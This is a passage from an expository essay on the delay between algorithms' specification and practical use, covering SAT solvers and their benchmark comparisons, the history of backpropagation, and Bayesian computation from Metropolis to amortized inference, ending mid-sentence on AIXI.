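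Learned clauses can fill up memory, so Chaff deletes those that are no longer relevant. It also restarts the search, thousands of times on hard formulas, but keeps the remaining learned clauses. Deleting clauses and restarting could in principle make a solver repeat itself forever, so Chaff waits longer before each successive restart.

In one test, Chaff solved 100 formulas from microprocessor verification in a total of less than 1,000 seconds. SATO, another leading solver, had failed on 32 of the first 41 when the researchers stopped the test. By Malik's rough estimate, GRASP could handle about 1,000 variables and Chaff about 10,000. Malik was one of Chaff's developers, but other researchers also found large gains on industrial formulas.

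### Why industrial formulas are easier than the worst case

Many of these formulas came from *bounded model checking*, in which engineers ask whether a system can reach a faulty state within a fixed number of steps. Each formula has variables for the system's state at each step and clauses that describe how one state leads to the next. Solvers with clause learning were up to a hundred times faster on these formulas than any other approach.

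The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have a "hidden structure" that solvers exploit without being designed to detect it. In a circuit, for example, each signal depends directly on only a few others, so a few good guesses can determine the values of many variables by unit propagation. This explanation is plausible, but it does not yet predict which formulas will be easy.

Fichte and colleagues describe two attempts to explain why practical solvers are fast. Some researchers look for measurable features of formulas that correlate with short running times, such as variables that form clusters with few links between them. These correlations don't guarantee that a solver will be fast on every formula with the feature. Other researchers prove running-time guarantees for algorithms that explicitly look for and use some kind of structure. But practical solvers use different algorithms,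 so the proofs don't explain why clause learning works so well.

The exceptions fit the idea of hidden structure. Solvers still do badly on some random formulas, which have no design to exploit, and on some formulas from cryptography, where designers try to leave no exploitable pattern. They also struggle with *parity* constraints, which require an odd or an even number of variables to be true. Unit propagation can deduce nothing from such a constraint until all but one of its variables have values. In a benchmark collection from the early 1990s, the modern solver Glucose could not solve five large parity formulas in 15 minutes, although it solved almost all the other formulas in under a second.

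Highly structured formulas can also be hard for solvers. The pigeonhole formulas, for example, encode the obviously false claim that *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes with no two sharing. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refuting them takes exponentially many steps in the proof system that basic clause learning uses, so a solver needs a stronger kind of reasoning to refute them quickly.

### Twenty years of hardware against twenty years of software

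Computers also became much faster over the same period. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tried to separate progress in solvers from progress in hardware by running old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one had a Xeon server processor from 2019.

They used 200 formulas of varied difficulty from a public benchmark set and gave each solver 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per formula. They also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to illustrate different methods. Some of these runs included *preprocessing*, which simplifies the formula before the search. The table shows how many of the 200 each solver solved.

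| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of these three | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of these three | 124 | 198 |
| Knuth: backtracking | 6 | 4 |
| Knuth: backtracking, with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
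| Knuth: backtracking with look-ahead | 15 | 20 |
| Knuth: look-ahead, with preprocessing | 8 | 15 |
| Knuth: clause learning | 31 | 98 |
| Knuth: clause learning, with preprocessing | 31 | 104 |

The best new solver on the old machine solved 106 formulas, and the best old solver on the new machine solved 93. By this measure, new software did slightly better than new hardware. But the three new solvers on the old machine together solved 124 formulas, the same number as the three old solvers on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. Their later article *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* cites the same experiment as showing that algorithmic progress "dominates", a stronger claim than these figures support.

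On average, the old solvers solved about 53 formulas on the old machine. New hardware alone raised that average by 27 and new software alone by 41, but the two together raised it by 138. About half of the combined gain therefore required both. One reason may be that developers tune solvers to the machines they have. MapleSAT won the 2019 competition and solved the most formulas on the new machine, but it was the weakest of the new solvers on the old machine.

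These results all come from one set of formulas, and the researchers warn that they may not carry over to others. The comparison also doesn't show the gain from introducing clause learning, because even the oldest of the six main solvers already had it. Knuth's programs give some idea of that gain. Clause learning solved 31 formulas on the 1999 machine, while plain backtracking solved only 4 even on the faster 2019 machine.

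Preprocessing did make up for it, raising backtracking's total on the new machine from 4 to 45. The most effective form is a limited version of the elimination rule from 1960. The solver eliminates a variable only if this doesn't increase the number of clauses, so the formula can't outgrow memory as it did on the IBM 704. Niklas Eén and Armin Biere published this version in 2005, more than forty years after Davis and colleagues dropped the original rule.

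### Past champions on the same machine

Some experts think progress since Chaff has been modest. Sakallah and Marques-Silva, who built GRASP, have both argued that performance has seen no major breakthrough for almost two decades. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The SAT Museum*. They collected past winners of the annual SAT competition and a few other historic solvers, repaired the old code, and ran everything on identical machines from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula.

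The table gives results for two sets of competition formulas. The 2011 counts come from *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), and the 2022 counts come from *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024).

| Solver | Solved of 300 (2011 set) | Solved of 400 (2022 set) |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1997) | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 |
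| BerkMin (2003) | 125 | 77 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 153 | 135 |
| MiniSat with SatELite preprocessing (2005) | 156 | 148 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2012) | 213 | 201 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 245 | 284 |

The hardware is the same throughout, so the whole improvement comes from software. On the 2022 set, Kissat-MAB solved six times as many formulas as Chaff. No single year accounts for most of this improvement. Biere and colleagues describe slow progress with a jump every three to five years, and credit one of the jumps to preprocessing. But other improvements seem to have mattered more at that point. By their own counts, MiniSat solved 135 of the 2022 formulas without the preprocessor and only 13 more with it.

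Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they organise the competition or enter solvers in it, so they have an interest in showing progress. Developers also tune new solvers on formulas from past competitions, which could inflate the newer solvers' scores on old sets. Such tuning can't explain Kissat-MAB's result on the 2022 formulas, which its developers had not seen. Recent competitions might also favour formulas suited to recent solvers, but progress on the 2011 set is much the same.

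A solver's success rate still depends heavily on the choice of formulas. GRASP solved 38% of the formulas in the Time Leap Challenge but under 2% of the 2022 set, even with more time. The winner of the 2023 competition solved 285 of that year's 400 formulas, while the 2022 winner solved 232. On the 2022 formulas, the 2023 winner solved 272 and the 2022 winner solved 281. The 2023 winner's new technique helps with hard combinatorial problems, and Biere and colleagues ask whether the teams had submitted many formulas of that kind in 2023.

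The competitions also made solvers more reliable. In 2002 only 4 of the 19 entrants used GRASP's architecture, and many solvers crashed. If a solver wrongly reported that a formula was unsatisfiable, the organisers could catch the error only if another solver found a solution. Since 2013 solvers that report a formula as unsatisfiable have had to output a proof, which a separate program can check. Some proofs of this kind are far too long for people to read, such as the 200-terabyte proof that settled an open question about Pythagorean triples.

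### The dates for SAT

The specification dates from 1960, when Davis and Putnam published a procedure meant for computers. The prototype, the first working program, followed in 1962. The best date for a practical system is probably 2001, when Chaff made large industrial formulas manageable. That gives a lag of 41 years from specification to practical system, 39 of them after the prototype.

The start and end dates are both debatable. Logicians already had truth tables, an exact method for SAT, in the 1920s, and counting from then gives about 80 years. Ending the count at GRASP gives 36 years, and Moskewicz and colleagues reported that industry was already using GRASP and SATO before Chaff appeared.

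Better hardware was still necessary. The IBM 704 had 32,768 words of fast memory, about 150 kilobytes, while Chaff typically used 50 to 150 megabytes. Even if someone had thought of clause learning in 1962, the machine could have stored very few learned clauses.

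## Why did backpropagation take decades to train useful networks?

One researcher had published backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, in exact form by 1970, but networks trained with it did not clearly beat rival methods at recognising speech and photographs until about 2010 to 2012. The exponential search that developers of SAT solvers had to get around cannot explain this delay, because each step of backpropagation takes little computation.

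### The chain rule, run backwards

A neural network's *weights* are its adjustable numbers. To train the network, a program compares the network's outputs with known correct answers and changes the weights to reduce the error. It uses the *gradient*, a list of how fast the error changes with each weight. *Gradient descent* then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

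A network with two weights in a row is enough to show how backpropagation finds the gradient:

$$h = \tanh(w_1 x), \qquad y = w_2 h, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2.$$

Here *x* is the input, *h* the output of a hidden neuron, *y* the network's answer, *t* the correct answer and *E* the error. The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Suppose *x* = 1, *t* = 1.5, *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 2. Running the network forward gives *h* ≈ 0.462, *y* ≈ 0.924 and *E* ≈ 0.166.

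The backward pass starts from the error and applies the chain rule of calculus, multiplying by one local derivative at a time:

1. ∂E/∂y = y − t ≈ −0.576
2. ∂E/∂w₂ = −0.576 × h ≈ −0.266
3. ∂E/∂h = −0.576 × w₂ ≈ −1.152
4. ∂E/∂w₁ = −1.152 × (1 − h²) × x ≈ −0.906

Both weights have negative derivatives, so increasing them lowers the error. Subtracting a tenth of each derivative gives *w*₁ ≈ 0.591 and *w*₂ ≈ 2.027, and the error falls to about 0.090. The last line reuses the value −1.152 instead of recomputing it from the error, which saves a great deal of computation in a network with many layers.

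### Why the gradient is cheap

The obvious way to get a gradient is to change each weight slightly in turn, run the network again and measure how the error changes. With *n* weights, this takes *n* + 1 runs. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, experimented with a "jitters machine" that estimated one derivative per cycle this way, but it never learned well.

Backpropagation gets all the derivatives in one backward pass. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains why this takes so little computation. Suppose a program computes the error in *T* elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications. The backward pass visits each link between an operation and one of its inputs exactly once, and does a fixed amount of work there. Each operation has only a few inputs, so

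$$\text{cost}(E \text{ and its gradient}) \le C \cdot T,$$

where *C* depends on the kinds of operation but not on the number of weights. Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky proved this in 1984.

The value of *C* depends on what one counts. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives exactly 3 for multiplications in programs that only add, subtract and multiply. According to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the total computation is often four to five times that of one evaluation. For a network with 60 million weights, that is the work of about five evaluations instead of 60 million. But the method needs a lot of memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate values from the forward pass. A program can store fewer of them if it recomputes the rest.

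Computing the gradient quickly doesn't guarantee good training. Gradient descent takes many steps and can stop at a *local minimum*, where no small change to the weights helps although better weights exist. Finding the best weights can be very hard. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights fit a set of examples perfectly, even for a network of three on/off neurons. Backpropagation avoids exponential search because it only looks for weights that improve on the current ones.

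### Who invented it?

Several people invented backpropagation independently, usually for purposes that had nothing to do with neural networks.

| Year | Who | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus | Gradients for control problems, by repeated use of the chain rule |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | The general algorithm, for tracing rounding errors |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos | The algorithm in a PhD thesis, with an application to political forecasting |
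| 1981–82 | Paul Werbos | Published application to neural networks |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Experiments in which hidden neurons learned useful features |

Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits Linnainmaa with the first explicit and efficient version of backpropagation for arbitrary networks of operations. Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish and did not mention neural networks. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa never promoted the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and a group modelling chemical processes may have used it about five years earlier.

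The essay *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on interviews with the pioneers, gives Werbos the most credit because neural network researchers took up the method after he published it. David Rumelhart rediscovered it in 1982 without knowing of Werbos's work. In a 2018 interview reported in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, Rumelhart's co-author on the 1986 paper, confirmed that many people had invented backpropagation before them.

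The best date for the specification of backpropagation is 1970, the year of Linnainmaa's algorithm. The algorithm covers neural networks as a special case, so applying it to them needed no new mathematics. Work from the early 1960s came very close, but it presented the method for control problems that unfold step by step.

### What the universal approximation theorem left open

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved the *universal approximation theorem*. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε above zero. Some network with a single hidden layer then satisfies

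$$\left| f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \right| < \varepsilon$$

everywhere in the region, where σ is an S-shaped curve such as tanh and *N* is the number of hidden neurons.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it gives no way to find them and doesn't limit *N* to a practical size. For a yes-or-no question about 100 on/off inputs, the simplest construction uses one hidden neuron for each input pattern whose answer is "yes", which could mean nearly 2^100 neurons. The theorem also doesn't give the number of examples a program would need to learn the function.

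The theorem therefore did little to speed up the development of useful networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had already shown in 1943 that networks of on/off neurons could represent any logical expression. Researchers had proof that good networks existed but lacked a way to train large ones.

### From zip codes to photographs

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had about 9,760 weights, and training it on 7,291 images took three days on a Sun workstation. It misread 5% of new digits, so if errors were independent, about 23% of five-digit codes would contain a mistake. By the late 1990s, banks were using later versions to read cheques.

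Wider success came much later. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall that two graduate students narrowly beat the best existing speech recognisers on a standard test in 2009. By 2012 Google had a production version that significantly improved voice search on Android phones.

The same year, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the network now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's, but was still basically the kind of network he had been building for years. They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. In the 2012 ImageNet competition it almost halved the error rate, and computer vision researchers quickly abandoned their hand-designed methods.

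The lag depends on both ends of the count:

| Start | To the zip-code reader (1989) | To speech recognition and AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Control theory (1960) | 29 years | 52 years |
| Linnainmaa (1970) | 19 years | 42 years |
| Werbos's thesis (1974) | 15 years | 38 years |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) | 3 years | 26 years |

The best single figure for the lag is 42 years, from 1970 to 2012, with the prototype in 1986. The zip-code reader is a weak end point because of its error rate. The bank systems are a fair end point for reading digits and would make the lag less than thirty years, but reading digits was a narrow use for such a general method.

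### On/off neurons and early refusals

Much of the delay before 1986 came from a mistaken idea about neurons. Early researchers modelled a neuron as a switch that is either on or off. A switch's output is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. If a switch replaced tanh, line 4 of the worked example would multiply by zero, and *w*₁ would never change.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single neurons by gradient descent around 1960, then spent years failing to train two layers of on/off neurons. Widrow later said they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. When Werbos proposed smooth neurons to Minsky in the early 1970s, Minsky replied that everybody knew neurons produced ones and zeros.

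Even people who understood backpropagation didn't want to use it. When Rumelhart explained it to Hinton in 1982, Hinton objected that it would get stuck in local minima. He worked on another method for more than a year before trying backpropagation, and he wrote the program alone because none of about ten students would help. These stories come from interviews given years later, so some details may be embellished, but Widrow's published designs do use on/off neurons.

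### Slow machines

Once researchers had accepted the method, slow computers seem to have been the largest obstacle. The best evidence comes from Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They asked whether plain backpropagation had failed on large networks or whether nobody had run it long enough. They used tanh neurons and simple random starting weights, with none of the newer training techniques, and ran the program on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games.

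The best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record at the time. Training took 114.5 hours. The GPU ran the forward and backward passes about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so without it the same run would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues also estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tested such networks on these digits in the 1990s. At that speed, training would have taken around ten years.

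Besides faster chips, people needed a convenient way to program them. Until 2007, programmers had to express their calculations as graphics operations. That year the chip maker NVIDIA released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs. The essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) calls the arrival of suitable hardware a fluke, since nobody had designed the chips for neural networks.

### Too little labelled data

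Large datasets mattered a great deal for recognising photographs, but less for digits and speech. AlexNet's training images came from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images in nearly 22,000 categories that Fei-Fei Li's team had assembled. Li faced a lot of scepticism while building it, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. No earlier collection was nearly as large, so even a fast computer could not have trained AlexNet in 1995.

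Cireşan and colleagues trained their network on 60,000 labelled images of digits that had been public since 1998. They distorted the images slightly before each pass, so the network almost never trained on the same one twice. The speech collection on which neural networks beat other methods in 2009 dated from about 1990.

A modern reconstruction of the 1989 zip-code reader gives a rough comparison of the effects of data and technique. The original images are lost, so the reconstruction uses digits from a later collection. It trains in about 90 seconds on a 2022 laptop.

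| Version of the 1989 network | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original method, 7,291 images | 82 |
| Original method, 50,000 images | 54 |
| Newer training techniques, 7,291 images | 32 |
| Newer training techniques, 50,000 images | 24 |

For this small network, newer techniques helped more than extra images, though one of those techniques was shifting each image by a pixel, an easy way to make more data. Getting much below 24 mistakes would probably have taken a larger network, and therefore a faster computer than anyone had in 1989.

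### Poor starting weights and activation functions

Deep networks were also hard to train because of the *vanishing gradient*. Each layer multiplies the backward signal by the slope of its neurons' *activation function*, the curve that turns a neuron's input into its output. For the logistic curve, a common choice in the 1980s, the slope is at most 0.25. Unless large weights compensate, ten such layers shrink the signal to about a millionth or less, and the early layers hardly learn.

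In 2006 researchers began to *pre-train* networks, using unlabelled data to set each layer's starting weights before backpropagation. They later found that *rectified linear units* made pre-training unnecessary in many networks. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so their slope for positive inputs is exactly 1. Bengio and colleagues count them among the advances that let AlexNet win.

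Such fixes helped but were not always necessary. Cireşan and colleagues trained a network with nine hidden layers from simple random weights, and it misclassified only 0.44% of the digits. At least for digits, poor starting weights and activation functions seem to have made training slower rather than impossible, which mattered much more on slow machines.

### Did researchers give up too soon?

By 2008 many researchers had moved from neural networks to *support vector machines*, a method with a cleaner mathematical theory. Support vector machines had also beaten backpropagation at reading handwritten digits, the task that had been backpropagation's showpiece.

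The loss of interest still slowed progress, because few people tested large networks. Cireşan and colleagues could find no published attempt to train really big plain networks on the standard set of handwritten digits. But their record came only three years after CUDA, so neglect can't have delayed progress much once the hardware was ready.

Doubt about neural networks may have delayed progress more in earlier years. IBM built custom chips for Deep Blue in the 1990s, and if more researchers had believed in neural networks, someone might have paid for chips to train them. A few groups did use specialised hardware for speech, and Bengio and colleagues credit them with showing that neural networks could match the best methods given enough processing power. It is hard to tell how much sooner a larger effort would have succeeded, since video game sales would not have funded the development of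 a neural network chip.

### Could more theory have shortened the wait?

On/off neurons were the obstacle that theory could most easily have removed. Control theorists already had the mathematics in the early 1960s, and a neural network researcher who read their papers might have thought of using smooth neurons. The 1986 experiments could then have happened at least ten years earlier, though the computers of the time could have trained only very small networks.

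With a better theory of training, researchers might also have worried less about local minima and found better starting weights sooner. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the vanishing gradient in 1991, well before any remedy was widely used. But existing theory was sometimes misleading. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Terrence Sejnowski recalls that, according to theorems in statistics, networks should not have been able to generalise from the small training sets available. In the 1980s, Sejnowski trained a network with 18,629 weights to read text aloud. Critics told him it would merely memorise its examples, but it also did well on new words.

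Deep networks succeeded without a good theory. Nine years after AlexNet, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) described the theory as still "in its infancy" and far behind practice. Better theory could not have supplied a million labelled photographs. Better algorithms might have reduced the computation needed, but Cireşan and colleagues set their record with an old algorithm and a much faster chip. More theory would probably have brought forward the start of serious experiments more than the first widely useful systems.

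## How did Bayesian inference become something a computer can do?

Bayesian inference calculates how probable each possible explanation is, given some data. The formula dates from the eighteenth century and fits on one line, but as late as 1985 statisticians were reporting success on problems with up to six unknowns. The calculation needs a sum whose number of terms grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, whereas backpropagation gets its gradient with about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

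### Bayes' rule and the normalizing sum

For an unknown quantity θ and data *y*, Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(y \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')}.$$

The *prior* p(θ) is the probability of a value of θ before anyone sees the data. The *likelihood* p(y | θ) is how probable the data would be if that value were true. The result, p(θ | y), is the *posterior*, the probability of the value given the data.

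Suppose a coin lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and all three are equally probable at first. Four tosses give heads, heads, tails, heads. The likelihoods are 3/256, 16/256 and 27/256, so the posterior probabilities are in the ratio 3 : 16 : 27. Dividing by the total, 46, gives 6.5%, 34.8% and 58.7%.

That total is the *normalizing sum*, and it has a term for every possible combination of the unknowns. With 20 unknowns and a grid of 10 values for each, there are 10^20 terms. At a billion terms a second, adding them would take over 3,000 years, and each further unknown multiplies the time by ten.

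Thomas Bayes wanted the probability that an event's chance of happening lies between two limits. Even with this single unknown, the calculation requires an integral, the continuous version of a sum. *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) explains that Bayes could solve it exactly only when there were few successes or few failures, and otherwise settled for upper and lower bounds. The historian Stephen Stigler speculates that this is why Bayes never published the essay, which Richard Price read to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death. In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace approximated the posterior with a bell curve, which works well when there is plenty of data. The next major advance came almost 180 years later.

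Complexity theory later gave a reason for the difficulty. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables with arrows showing direct influence, for example from diseases to symptoms. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. According to CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same for approximate inference in 1993. So unless P = NP, no method can quickly guarantee even a good approximation on every network. As with SAT, these theorems are about the worst case.

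### The Metropolis algorithm

The advance came from physicists at Los Alamos who wanted to predict the pressure of a fluid. They could easily calculate how probable one arrangement of particles was relative to another, but they could not compute the normalizing integral. *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues, 1953) described a random walk that visits each arrangement in proportion to its probability.

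For the coin, the three values have weights 3, 16 and 27, and the walk goes as follows:

1. Start at any value, say 50%.
2. Pick one of the other two values at random as a proposal.
3. Divide the proposal's weight by the current value's weight.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposal. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current value, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.

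Suppose the first proposal is 75%. The ratio is 27/16, so the walk moves there and records 75%. The next proposal is 25%, with a ratio of 3/27, or about 0.11. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.64, so the walk stays at 75% and records it again. In the long run, 75% makes up 58.7% of the records, which is its posterior probability. The program never needs the total of 46, because dividing both weights by it in step 3 would leave their ratio unchanged.

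Once many copies of the walk are in the right proportions, they stay that way because the moves between each pair of values balance. With 46,000 copies, the right proportions are 3,000 at 25%, 16,000 at 50% and 27,000 at 75%. At the next step, half of the 16,000 propose 75%, and all 8,000 of them move. Half of the 27,000 propose 50%, and 16/27 of those 13,500 move, which is also 8,000. The other pairs balance in the same way. Metropolis and colleagues used essentially this argument in their proof, and also showed that copies in the wrong proportions drift towards the right ones.

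Their fluid had 224 particles in two dimensions, or 448 unknowns. According to *The Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo Methods* (Betancourt, 2017), Arianna Rosenbluth programmed the method on the Los Alamos computer MANIAC. MANIAC took about three minutes to try moving every particle once, and four to five hours to calculate each point on the pressure curve, with an error of about 3%.

The method gives only approximate answers, and the proof doesn't establish how long the walk must run. Successive records are similar, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws. If the proposed steps are too large, the method rejects most of them, and if they are too small, the walk hardly moves.

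### Why did statisticians wait until 1990?

Methods of this kind are now called *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), because each step of the random walk depends only on the current position. Statisticians had plenty of chances to notice them. W. K. Hastings published a more general version in a statistics journal in 1970. In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman restored noisy images with an MCMC variant called the *Gibbs sampler*. It updates one unknown at a time, drawing the new value from that unknown's exact distribution given the current values of all the others.

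Most statisticians took notice of Markov chain Monte Carlo methods only in 1990, when Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed that the Gibbs sampler could handle ordinary statistical models. This was 37 years after the Metropolis algorithm was published. By February 1991, these methods were the subject of a three-day conference.

*A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Robert and Casella, 2008) attributes the delay partly to weak computers. The statistician Robert Kass went further, arguing that MCMC took off when it did because researchers could finally run it on their desktops. *From EM to Data Augmentation* (Tanner and Wong, 2010) disagrees. The computers of 1984 had already been powerful enough for the Gemans' work, and Tanner and Wong point out that by 1987 university departments had workstations that staff could use overnight for free, yet leading Bayesian statisticians were still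 recommending other methods.

Tanner and Wong think the main obstacle was the form of statistical problems. The particles in a fluid are all alike and obey one rule, while a statistical model may combine different kinds of unknowns, such as averages, error rates and missing answers. Statisticians first had to learn to add extra unknowns that make each step easy. For example, if some measurements are wildly wrong, the program can give every measurement its own unknown noise level. Once it has drawn values for those levels, it can redraw all the other unknowns together from a simple formula.

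Tanner and Wong have a stake in this explanation, since they introduced the trick to mainstream statistics in 1987, but the explanation fits the evidence better than computing power alone. A 1964 textbook, for example, described the Metropolis algorithm in its chapter on physics rather than the one on general principles. Kass's argument better explains why MCMC spread so fast after 1990 than why it started so late.

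Distrust also contributed to the delay. In 1987 the statistician Anthony O'Hagan published "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound". The algorithm's inventors also did little to promote it. *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm* (Gubernatis, 2005) notes that none of them used it again.

### BUGS, Hamiltonian methods and Stan

Early users of the Gibbs sampler had to write a new program for every problem, as Gilks, Thomas and Spiegelhalter (1994) explain in *A language and program for complex Bayesian modelling*. Their program, BUGS, made this unnecessary. The user lists how each quantity depends on others, and BUGS derives the sampling steps. It can do this because the distribution of one unknown, given all the rest, depends only on its near neighbours in the network of dependencies.

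Work on BUGS began in Cambridge in 1989, independently of Gelfand and Smith's work in Nottingham. A prototype ran in 1991, and a stable version followed in 1995. *The BUGS project* (Lunn, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) reports that the Windows version had over 30,000 registered users by 2009, in fields from ecology to archaeology.

Users soon tried harder models. Betancourt puts the limit of simple samplers at around ten unknowns, or fewer if the unknowns depend on each other in complicated ways. In many dimensions, most random steps lead away from the probable region, so a random walk has to take tiny steps.

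Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which physicists published in 1987, takes longer steps in better directions than a random walk does. It treats the current values as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions. The program gives the particle a random push, uses the landscape's gradient to simulate its motion, and proposes its final position as the next sample. A Metropolis step then corrects for errors in the simulation. If the number of unknowns grows a hundredfold, the computation per independent sample grows roughly 10,000-fold for a random walk but only about 300-fold for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

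The need for gradients and careful tuning kept Hamiltonian Monte Carlo out of general use. Software could later compute the gradients automatically, by the same backward pass that trains neural networks. The path length needed tuning because a short path barely moves the particle and a long one can bring it back to where it started. Hoffman and Gelman's sampler, introduced in *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (2011), extends the path until it begins to double back. It needed no tuning by hand and performed at least as well as a carefully tuned sampler. It became the core of Stan, a free program in the spirit of BUGS. According to *Towards practical PDMP sampling* (2025), Stan has arguably made Hamiltonian Monte Carlo the standard choice for general-purpose Bayesian sampling.

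### Replacing sampling with fitting

*Variational inference* avoids sampling from the posterior. The user chooses a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and the program looks for the member *q* closest to the posterior. It does this by maximising the right-hand side of

$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y,\theta) - \log q(\theta)\big].$$

Here p(y) is the normalizing sum, and the two sides are equal only if *q* is the posterior. The right-hand side doesn't contain the sum, so a program can improve it step by step with gradients. This is often much faster than MCMC, but the error doesn't vanish with more running time. If the posterior has two separate peaks, a single bell curve will typically fit one and miss the other.

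Both methods start from scratch on every new dataset. *Amortized inference* instead trains a neural network to output the posterior directly. A simulator draws values θ from the prior and generates data *y* from each. The network's weights φ are then adjusted to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log q_\phi\big(\theta^{(n)} \mid y^{(n)}\big),$$

which rewards the network for giving a high probability to the values that really produced the data. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, its output approaches the true posterior, as *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) explains. Training takes most of the computation, and each new dataset then needs very little. Free software such as Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues' *BayesFlow 2* (2026) makes the technique easy to try.

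The network is reliable only on data like those it was trained on. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) warns that its approximation is valid only within the range that the simulator covers. Networks also tend to work for only one experimental design. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), which deals with a model of quick human decisions, notes that changing the number of parameters or the amount of data can require a new network.

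Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, partly removed this restriction. Their network takes a description of the model as input along with the data, so one network can handle different priors, likelihoods and numbers of unknowns. On their benchmarks, its approximations were competitive with the No-U-Turn sampler's and took much less computation per problem. But its basic output is always a bell curve, so it still has trouble with posteriors that have several peaks.

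### Inference over all programs

All these methods need someone to choose the possible explanations in advance. Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method in the 1960s that considers every explanation a computer could express. In *Solomonoff induction*, the hypotheses are all the programs for a universal computer *U*, and a program *p* that is ℓ(p) bits long has weight 2^−ℓ(p). The probability of seeing data that begin with the string *x* is

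$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum covers the programs whose output begins with *x*. To predict the next bit, the method divides the total weight of the programs that continue with a 1 by the total weight of those that fit the data so far.

Suppose just two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and continues with a 0, and the other is 14 bits long and continues with a 1. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the method predicts a 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%.

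No computer, however large, can carry out the full calculation. Some programs run for a very long time before producing any output and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can distinguish the two. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value, but there is no way to calculate how much is still missing. Solomonoff's method stretches the definition of an in-principle solution because it would need a machine that can complete infinitely many steps, unlike exhaustive chess search, which would finish on a big enough machine.

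Marcus Hutter's AIXI, first described in 2000, extends the idea from prediction to action. At each step *t* the agent takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Looking *m* steps ahead, AIXI chooses

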